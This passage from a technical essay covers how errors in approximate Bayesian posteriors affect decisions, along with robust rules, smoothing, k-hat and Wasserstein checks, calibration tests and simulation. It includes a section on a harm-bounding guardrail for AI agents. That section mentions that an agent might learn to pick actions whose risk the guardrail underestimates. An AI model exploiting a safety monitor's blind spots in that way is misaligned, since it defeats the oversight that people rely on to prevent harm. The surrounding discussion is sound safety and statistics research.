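A neighbourhood is easier to set if it has familiar units. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, ask the user to name a variable and a distance ε by which it might change. A doctor might specify how far a patient's cholesterol reading could plausibly vary. The agent finds each treatment's lowest utility within that range and chooses the treatment whose lowest utility is highest. A larger ε can lower this worst-case utility but cannot raise it, because the wider range still includes every value it did before.

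Harikumar and colleagues use this rule to decide which data to collect. In a simulation with three treatments, their method led to better outcomes than five alternatives when the variable was perturbed, both on average and in the worst 10% of cases. Its recommendations also changed less often than those of a similar method that didn't account for perturbations. When nothing was perturbed, that similar method was more accurate. On data about knee osteoarthritis, their method did well when ε was 0.7 but poorly when it was 20. The method protects against changes in a variable that someone has specified. It still takes the predicted utilities from the agent's approximate beliefs, so it doesn't protect against errors in those beliefs.

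### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply caution to AI safety by proposing a guardrail that rejects an action if an upper bound on its probability of harm exceeds a set limit. The guardrail uses a list of theories about the world, each with its own posterior probability, instead of all distributions near q. Suppose there are three theories.

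| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 1.7% probability of harm. The guardrail instead ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps only theory 1, and the bound is 0.1%. With α at 0.05, it also keeps theory 2, because 0.08/0.98 is about 0.082, and the bound rises to 5%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three, and the bound is 60%. If the limit is 2%, the guardrail allows the action with α at 0.1 and rejects it at the two smaller values.

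Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The proof doesn't require independent observations, but the true theory has to be on the list. For independent observations they also give a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm (theory 3 in the example). This rule is safe once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

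The guarantee can require a very cautious setting of α. In the experiment, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the run. The hidden values give 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005.

Across 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and the bound was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the probability of harm over the theories.

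Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the risk over the whole run below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. Applying a limit that low depends on tail probabilities, which approximations get most wrong.

The proofs use the exact posterior over theories. If variational inference drops theory 3 from the example, KL(q‖p) is only 0.02 nats, but the bound at α = 0.01 falls from 60% to 5%. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of such errors as an open problem. They add that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, in which case the errors would no longer be random.

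### Smoothing the choice

Cautious rules move the threshold, but the action still changes abruptly when q crosses it. A smoothed rule avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on expected loss:

probability of action a ∝ e^(−β R_q(a))

Economists call this quantal response. When β is large, the agent almost always takes the best action under q, and when β is zero, it chooses all actions equally often. With two actions whose expected losses differ by D, the agent takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)).

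The grower can pay 5 to protect a crop worth 100. The exact probability of frost is 10%, so leaving the crop uncovered has a regret of 5. The table gives the average regret when q puts the probability just below the 5% threshold, just above it, or at exactly 10%.

| Rule | q gives 4.9% | q gives 5.1% | q gives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the best action under q | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 2.99 | 2.01 | 0.00 |
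| β = 1 | 2.62 | 2.38 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 1.89 |

Smoothing almost removes the jump between 4.9% and 5.1%, but the average of the two regrets is 2.5 under every rule. Smoothing also means that the grower sometimes leaves the crop uncovered even when q is right. With two actions and an accurate q, this raises the average loss by at most 0.28/β, so β has to suit the size of the losses.

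Smoothing helps little when the error is large. In the beam example, q makes skipping the precaution look better by 0.89. With β at 1, the engineer still skips it 71% of the time, and average regret falls only from 12.5 to 8.9.

The smoothed rule is more useful when many agents share one approximation. Suppose again that 10,000 growers face a 6% chance of frost, so that each wrong choice has a regret of 1, and all rely on an estimate of 4.9%. Under the ordinary rule, all 10,000 leave their crops uncovered. If each uses the smoothed rule with β at 1 and randomizes independently, about 5,250 leave them uncovered. But if the shared estimate is the correct 6%, about 2,700 growers still choose wrongly under the smoothed rule, while none would under the ordinary rule.

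Smoothing also makes it easier to test a predictor for decision calibration. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* proves that, if agents always take the action that looks best, the number of examples needed for the test grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features needed to describe their losses. If they use the smoothed rule, that number need not grow with the number of features.

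## Checking whether an approximation is good enough for a decision

An agent that has only the approximation q cannot calculate its regret, but it can check q by evaluating the prior times the likelihood at chosen values of θ, by simulating cases from its model, or by comparing past predictions with outcomes. Some of the resulting checks are much better suited to decisions than others.

### The k-hat statistic

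The most common general check uses the importance ratio

r(θ) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

which equals p/q times the constant p(D). If q were exact, r would be the same everywhere. It is large where q gives too little probability, so a few very large ratios are a warning sign. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, turn this into a single number:

1. Draw S values of θ from q and calculate the ratio for each.
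2. Keep the largest fifth of the ratios, or the largest 3√S if that is fewer. With 1,000 draws, this keeps about 95.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extreme values in a sample, to the ratios kept. Its shape parameter is k-hat.

A generalized Pareto distribution with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k. So M_α from the section on tails, the average of (p/q)^α over q, is finite when α is below 1/k and infinite when α is above it, and k-hat estimates this k. If k is below 0.5, the ratios have finite variance and weighted averages converge at the usual rate. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the variance is infinite, but Vehtari and colleagues found that the averages are still usable in practice. Above 0.7 the averages are unreliable.

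*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposed judging q itself by the same cutoff. Reweighting usually improves on q, so if the reweighted averages are unreliable, q is probably worse. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) describes a later revision that makes the cutoff stricter for small samples. For S draws, the cutoff is 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which gives 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. It stops rising when it reaches 0.7, at about 2,200 draws.

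The check does not require the value of p(D), and k stays the same if the agent expresses the unknowns on a different scale. The check does not depend on the loss.

### Two loads that pass the check

The beam from the section on tails fails if the sum of two correlated loads exceeds 5.196, and the factorized fit makes failure 122 times too improbable. The value of k for this fit follows from a short calculation. Let ρ be the correlation between the loads and v the exact variance of their sum s. The fit gives the sum a variance of (1 − ρ)v, so

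p^α q^(1−α) ∝ exp[−(s²/2v) × (1 − αρ)/(1 − ρ)]

in the direction of the sum. The integral of this expression is M_α up to a constant, and it is finite only if αρ is less than 1. The difference between the loads sets no further limit, because q gives it a larger variance than p does. M_α is therefore finite for α below 1/ρ, and k = ρ.

With a correlation of 0.5, k is 0.5 and the fit passes the usual cutoff of 0.7. Because k does not depend on the failure point, it is 0.5 whether q understates the probability of failure by a factor of 2 or 370,000. At a correlation of 0.7, where k reaches the cutoff, q understates the probability of a three-standard-deviation event by a factor of about 60,000. At a correlation of 0.9, the fit fails the check, although using it to estimate either load under squared error still gives zero regret.

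The reactor example is worse, because k is zero, a perfect score, even though the Gaussian q₁ leaves out the second peak. That peak is narrower than q₁, so p/q₁ has an upper limit and all its moments are finite. The ratio is almost exactly 0.9 below about 335 degrees and rises only above that, and 1,000 draws from q₁ have about a 3% chance of including any temperature above 340.

### Why reweighting rarely finds the failure

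When k-hat is below 0.7, Yao and colleagues recommend using the ratios to correct q. The corrected estimate of the average of a function h is

Σ h(θᵢ) r(θᵢ) / Σ r(θᵢ)

over the draws θᵢ from q. For the probability of failure, h is 1 if the beam fails and 0 otherwise. The beam fails with probability 0.000011 under q, so the chance that 1,000 draws include no failure is

(1 − 0.000011)^1000 ≈ 0.989

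In 99% of cases every h(θᵢ) is zero, so the corrected estimate is also zero. In the other 1%, a single failing draw has, on average, about 122 times the mean weight, and the estimate is roughly 10%, compared with an exact figure of 0.135%. It takes about 63,000 draws to have an even chance of including at least one failure. Pareto smoothing replaces the largest ratios with values from the fitted distribution. This makes the weights more stable but, like any reweighting, cannot correct the estimate if none of the draws is a failure.

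Vehtari and colleagues also suggest calculating k-hat for the function of interest, h. If h can be zero, they multiply the ratios by √(1 + h²). For the beam, this factor is 1 for every draw without a failure, so in 99% of cases the result equals the ordinary k-hat. The theoretical value is also unchanged, because multiplying the ratios by a bounded factor never below 1 cannot change which moments are finite. The function-specific version can give extra warning only when the loss is unbounded.

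Reweighting works better when the decision depends on common events. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* uses importance weights to correct the risks that enter a decision. In one application, a planner chooses quarantine rates that must bring an epidemic under control with a posterior probability of at least 90%. The method draws scenarios from q, keeps the highest-weighted ones until they make up 90% of the total weight, and finds the cheapest quarantine that works in all of them. It can also limit the average shortfall in the worst 10% of cases. A second application sets drug doses, with a required probability of 80%.

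These evaluations used 40 draws per simulated dataset, which may be adequate for risks of 10% or 20% but cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The method fits q by minimizing KL(q‖p), partly because the weights behave better when q concentrates on a peak of p. The reactor example shows the danger in that reasoning, because the draws from q₁ never reach the second peak and their weights are therefore almost perfectly even.

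### Bounds on means and standard deviations

Huggins and colleagues look for guarantees about the quantities that users report. They start from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn q into p. W₁ is the smallest possible average distance moved, and W₂ is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance. Both are in the units of θ, so unlike KL divergence, they grow when θ is scaled up. If W₂ is at most ε, the means of q and p differ by at most ε, and so do their standard deviations for each unknown.

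Calculating W₂ directly would require p, so they bound it:

W₂ ≤ C (e^(D₂) − 1)^(1/4)

C measures the spread of q, and D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of M₂. To bound D₂, they trap log p(D) between two quantities that the agent can estimate with draws from its approximations. The lower one is the average of log r, known as the ELBO, which ordinary variational inference already maximizes. The upper one, the CUBO, is half the logarithm of the average of r². It exceeds log p(D) by exactly D₂/2, and therefore

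D₂ ≤ 2 (CUBO − ELBO)

The ELBO may come from a second approximation, chosen to tighten the bound. D₂ is infinite for the factorized Gaussian fit to the two loads, so the method gives no finite bound for that fit. Huggins and colleagues avoid this by fitting Student-t distributions and minimizing the CUBO. They use k-hat only to decide whether to trust the estimate of the CUBO.

The tests used the eight schools model and a small regression with two correlated coefficients. In the table, the covariance error is the square root of the largest error in the variance along any direction. For comparison, the exact posterior's largest standard deviation along any direction is 9.7 for eight schools and 0.93 for the regression.

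| Fit | k-hat | Bound on W₂ | Covariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, Student-t with 40 degrees of freedom | 0.55 | 15 | 0.95 |
| Eight schools, Student-t with 8 degrees of freedom | 0.40 | 29 | 1.3 |
| Regression, factorized, lowest KL(q‖p) | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
| Regression, factorized, lowest CUBO | 0.34 | 8.4 | 0.72 |
| Regression, correlations allowed | −0.93 | 0.39 | below 0.1 |

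For eight schools, the fit with the lower k-hat is less accurate. In the regression, a factorized fit has a k-hat of 0.34 although it misses a strong correlation. Huggins and colleagues conclude that k-hat shows whether q is a good source of draws for reweighting, but not whether q is accurate. Their bound doesn't rank fits reliably either, since it puts the two factorized regression fits in the wrong order. It is also loose: for the better eight schools fit, the bound is 15, which is larger than the scale of the posterior, although the error in the means was only 0.14.

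### Why a Wasserstein bound says little about an event

The Wasserstein distance W₁ also limits errors in the averages of smooth functions. If a function's slope is never steeper than K and W₁ is at most ε, its averages under q and p differ by at most Kε. This bound doesn't apply to the probability of an event, which is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, because no finite K limits the slope at a jump. In the earlier example, moving 10% of the probability from 349.99 to 350.01 degrees changes the probability of exceeding the critical temperature by 10 percentage points, although W₁ is only 0.002.

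An indirect bound is possible. Replace the jump at a failure point c with a ramp that rises from 0 at c − w to 1 at c. The slope of the ramp is 1/w, so

p(s > c) ≤ q(s > c − w) + ε/w

for any width w. For the beam, the exact W₁ between the two distributions of the total load is 0.40. The best choice of w then shows only that the probability of failure is at most 17%, while the engineer's threshold is 0.01%. To show that the precaution was unnecessary, W₁ would have to be below about 0.00002.

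The bound on D₂ is more useful here because e^(D₂) − 1 is the chi-square divergence, which directly limits an event's probability under the exact posterior, given its probability under q. For the most accurate regression fit, D₂ is at most 0.006. By the formula in the section on tails, an event with a probability below 1.6 in a million under that fit has an exact probability below 0.0001. For the better eight schools fit, D₂ is at most 1.6, and the formula ensures that an event's exact probability is below 5% only if its probability under q is below 0.06%.

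All of this assumes that the estimates of the CUBO and ELBO are accurate. In the reactor example, an agent that estimated both with draws from q₁ would usually find a D₂ of about 0, although the exact value is about 16. The draws come from the approximation being tested, so they rarely land in the regions it leaves out.

### Distances to repair and failure

Under Plummer's definition, q is ε-adequate if its best action is acceptable, meaning that its regret is at most ε. Two distances describe how secure that verdict is:

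- If q is inadequate, the repair distance is the smallest KL divergence from q to a distribution whose best action is acceptable.
- If q is adequate, the failure distance is the smallest KL divergence from q to a distribution whose best action is unacceptable.

Suppose an engineer estimates a load under squared error and tolerates a regret of 0.25, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.5. Let q be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Shifting its mean by h produces a distribution whose KL divergence from q is h²/2 nats. If the mean of q is off by 0.8, it has to move by 0.3 to be acceptable, so the repair distance is 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats. If the mean is off by only 0.2, a further error of 0.3 would bring it to the limit, so the failure distance is also 0.045 nats.

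For the beam, skipping the precaution has a regret of 12.5. With a tolerance of 1, the factorized fit is inadequate, and the repair distance (the information distance to the threshold) is 0.00013 nats. With a tolerance of 13, both actions are acceptable, so no error in q could cause a failure.

Plummer also asks which changes in the action a whole family of approximations can produce. The family's coverage defect η is the worst regret per nat that it cannot avoid. If the exact posterior is within ρ nats of the current fit, for small ρ, the best adjustment within the family leaves a regret of at most ηρ.

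Suppose an agent must report the variances and correlation of two independent standard Gaussian unknowns under squared error, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 on the correlation. A factorized family can adjust the variances but not the correlation, and its coverage defect is 4ω. With ω at 0.5 and a possible error of 0.1 nats, the unavoidable regret is up to 0.2. The factorized family is good enough if the agent tolerates regret of 0.2, but an agent that tolerates only 0.1 needs a family that can represent correlations. Plummer separately measures the extra penalty when a family can produce the right action only by distorting other beliefs, as in the beam example.

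### A closer fit that makes a worse decision

A small example shows that the ranking of approximations can depend on the decision. The exact posterior has four Gaussian unknowns, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.70, the last two have a correlation of 0.35, and the pairs are independent of each other. Plummer compares three approximations that all keep the exact variances. One keeps only the 0.70 correlation, one keeps only the 0.35 correlation, and one keeps neither.

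The two decisions are to estimate the average of (θ₁ + θ₂)²/2 and the average of (θ₃ + θ₄)²/2, both under squared error. The exact answers are 1.70 and 1.35. An approximation that omits the relevant correlation gives 1 in each case.

| Correlation kept | KL(q‖p) | Regret, first decision | Regret, second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 0.35 | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.698 | 0.49 | 0.1225 |

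The approximation with a divergence of 0.074 nats is much closer to p than the one with 0.624 nats, but it does worse on the second decision. An agent facing both decisions with equal stakes should still prefer the closer approximation, because its total regret is 0.1225, compared with 0.49 for the other.

The closer fit would also mislead an agent worried about a large sum of the last two unknowns. The exact probability that this sum is more than three standard deviations above its mean is 0.00135, but the closer fit underestimates it by a factor of about 5.5.

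This framework cannot serve as a routine check for two reasons. First, the coverage defect assumes a smooth optimum, so it does not apply to threshold choices like those for the beam and the reactor, although the repair and failure distances are still well defined. Second, finding the acceptable actions requires expected losses under p, which Plummer treats as known, leaving their estimation for later work. The framework is therefore most useful for designing approximations on test problems where p is available.

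### Checking predictions against outcomes

An agent with a record of similar decisions can check an approximation without knowing p by testing for decision calibration, which means that predicted losses match actual losses. A basic test groups past cases by the action the agent took and compares the average predicted loss with the average actual loss in each group. Without the grouping, an approximation could look accurate overall even if it understated the risk when the agent skipped a precaution and overstated it when the agent took one.

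*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys a related measure, calibration decision loss, for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. For one decision, it is how much more the agent loses on average by acting as if the forecasts were the true probabilities than by using the best rule for turning forecasts into actions. The general measure is the largest such difference over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

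Suppose the grower receives a forecast of 2% on a fifth of nights, but frost follows on 10% of those nights. The forecasts on other nights are accurate. If the grower trusts the forecasts and uses the usual threshold of 5%, they leave the crop uncovered on the nights with a 2% forecast and lose 10 on average, instead of the 5 they would lose by covering it. Averaged over all nights, the extra loss is 1 per night. A grower with a threshold of 15% would lose nothing extra by trusting the forecasts, because 2% and 10% lead to the same action.

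The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, which here is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016. If this error is e, calibration decision loss lies between e² and 2e. The loss reaches 2e when every forecast is ½ and the true frequency is ½ + e. It is only about e² when forecasts are spread evenly and all too high by e, which is another case of the flat maximum. But if losses range up to a million, an expected calibration error of 0.001 allows an average loss of up to 2,000 per decision.

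Forecasts can pass these checks and still be of little use. A forecaster who gives the average frequency of frost every night has no calibration error, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* notes that such a constant prediction is also decision calibrated. A good score means that the agent cannot make better use of those forecasts, but other forecasts might lead to much better decisions.

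Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, distinguish two benefits of perfect calibration. The agent's average loss is what it expected ("no surprises"), and no other way of responding to the forecasts would have done better ("no regrets"). They show that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, because forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1 and the best response to each value could be different. Estimation becomes possible if the response is required to be monotone, but not if it is only required to change smoothly with the forecast. For a precaution, a monotone response means acting when the forecast is above some cutoff. The grower can therefore calculate the loss each cutoff would have produced over past nights and compare the lowest with the loss at the 5% cutoff.

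All these checks use observed outcomes, so they test the model and the approximation together. If frost is more common than predicted, the grower cannot tell from the record whether the error comes from q or from the model. For rare events, the record may contain no relevant cases.

### Simulated decisions

Simulation can isolate the error in the approximation. Yao and colleagues draw a true value from the prior, draw data given that value, fit q to the simulated data, and record the probability that q gives to values below the true one. If inference is exact, these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. Yao and colleagues test only whether the probabilities are symmetric around one half, because variational fits would rarely pass a test of uniformity. Asymmetry means that the centre of q is biased.

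The factorized fit for the beam passes the symmetry test because its means are exact, but checking how often the true total load falls in the tails of q would reveal the error. If every simulated posterior has the same shape as the one in the example, 5% of the true total loads lie above the 99th percentile of q, compared with 1% if q were accurate.

The same simulation can test decisions directly:

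1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior and data D* from the likelihood given θ*.
2. Fit q to D* and choose the action a_q with the lowest expected loss under q.
3. Record the predicted loss R_q(a_q) and the realized loss L(θ*, a_q).
4. Repeat many times, and compare the averages for each action separately.

Given the data D*, the true value θ* is a draw from the exact posterior, so the realized loss has mean R_p(a_q), which the agent could not calculate directly. If the average realized loss across the simulated cases differs from the average loss expected under q, then q gives inaccurate expected losses for the actions chosen with it. To find evidence of regret, the agent has to apply another rule to the same cases, such as always taking the precaution. If that rule has a lower average realized loss, acting on q has positive regret on average.

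For beams like the one in the example, the predicted loss from skipping the precaution averages 0.11 and the realized loss averages 13.5. With 2,000 simulated beams, the chance of at least one failure is 93%, compared with 2% if q were right. The test is therefore quite powerful, but it requires 2,000 runs of inference. An engineer can reduce this number by simulating heavily loaded beams more often and weighting the results to compensate.

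Yao and colleagues point out two weaknesses of their simulations that also apply to the decision version. The results are averages over datasets that the model could produce, so an approximation can pass and still be poor for the agent's data. The simulations also assume that the model is right. As with real outcomes, a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would predict its own losses correctly, so the agent should look at the size of the realized loss as well as the gap between predicted and realized loss.

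### An order of work

A check of the whole posterior demands far more accuracy than a single decision needs in some respects, and far too little in others. An agent with a particular decision to make can proceed in this order:

1. **State the loss.** For the beam, the precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000, so the threshold is a failure probability of 0.0001.
2. **Compute the margin under q.** The factorized fit gives 0.000011, which is 0.000089 below the threshold.
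3. **Find the error that would flip the action.** The exact probability would have to be about nine times the approximate one, a change of 0.00013 nats.
4. **Spend computation on that probability.** Use draws from the region where the event occurs, and leave the rest of the posterior alone unless the answer is still close to the threshold.

The third step can end the process early. If the precaution cost 2,000, the threshold would be 20%, and the probability of failure would have to be about 18,000 times its value under q to reach it. KL(p‖q) would then be at least 1.8 nats, so the engineer can skip the precaution if there is good evidence that it is smaller. At the original threshold, an error of 0.00013 nats would be enough to change the decision, and no general check described here could rule out an error that small.

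For the fourth step, the engineer first finds the most probable pair of loads that would make the beam fail, about 2.6 each, by maximizing the prior times the likelihood over pairs whose sum exceeds 5.196. The engineer then draws 1,000 pairs from independent Gaussians centred there, with variance 1, and weights each failing pair by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the density of these Gaussians. The average estimates the probability of failure multiplied by p(D). Another 1,000 draws, from a version of q with each variance raised to 1.5, estimate p(D) to within about 2%.

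Dividing one by the other gives a failure probability of 0.00135 with a standard error of about 0.00008, so the engineer should clearly take the precaution. The calculation takes 2,000 evaluations of the prior and likelihood, whereas 2,000 draws from q would have only about a 2% chance of including any failures.

The same approach works in the reactor example, even though q₁ misses the second peak. Draws spread evenly between 350 and 400 degrees find that peak immediately. If the operator uses draws from q₁ to estimate p(D), their estimate will usually be a tenth too low, and they will calculate a meltdown probability of 10.9% instead of 9.8%. Both figures are well above the 5% threshold.

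The method depends on knowing where the loss occurs. For the beam and the reactor, a simple inequality defines that region. When a disaster can happen in many ways, the search may miss one of them, and the estimate will then usually be too low. An agent that finds a probability just below the threshold should therefore look for other ways the disaster could happen before it skips a cheap precaution.
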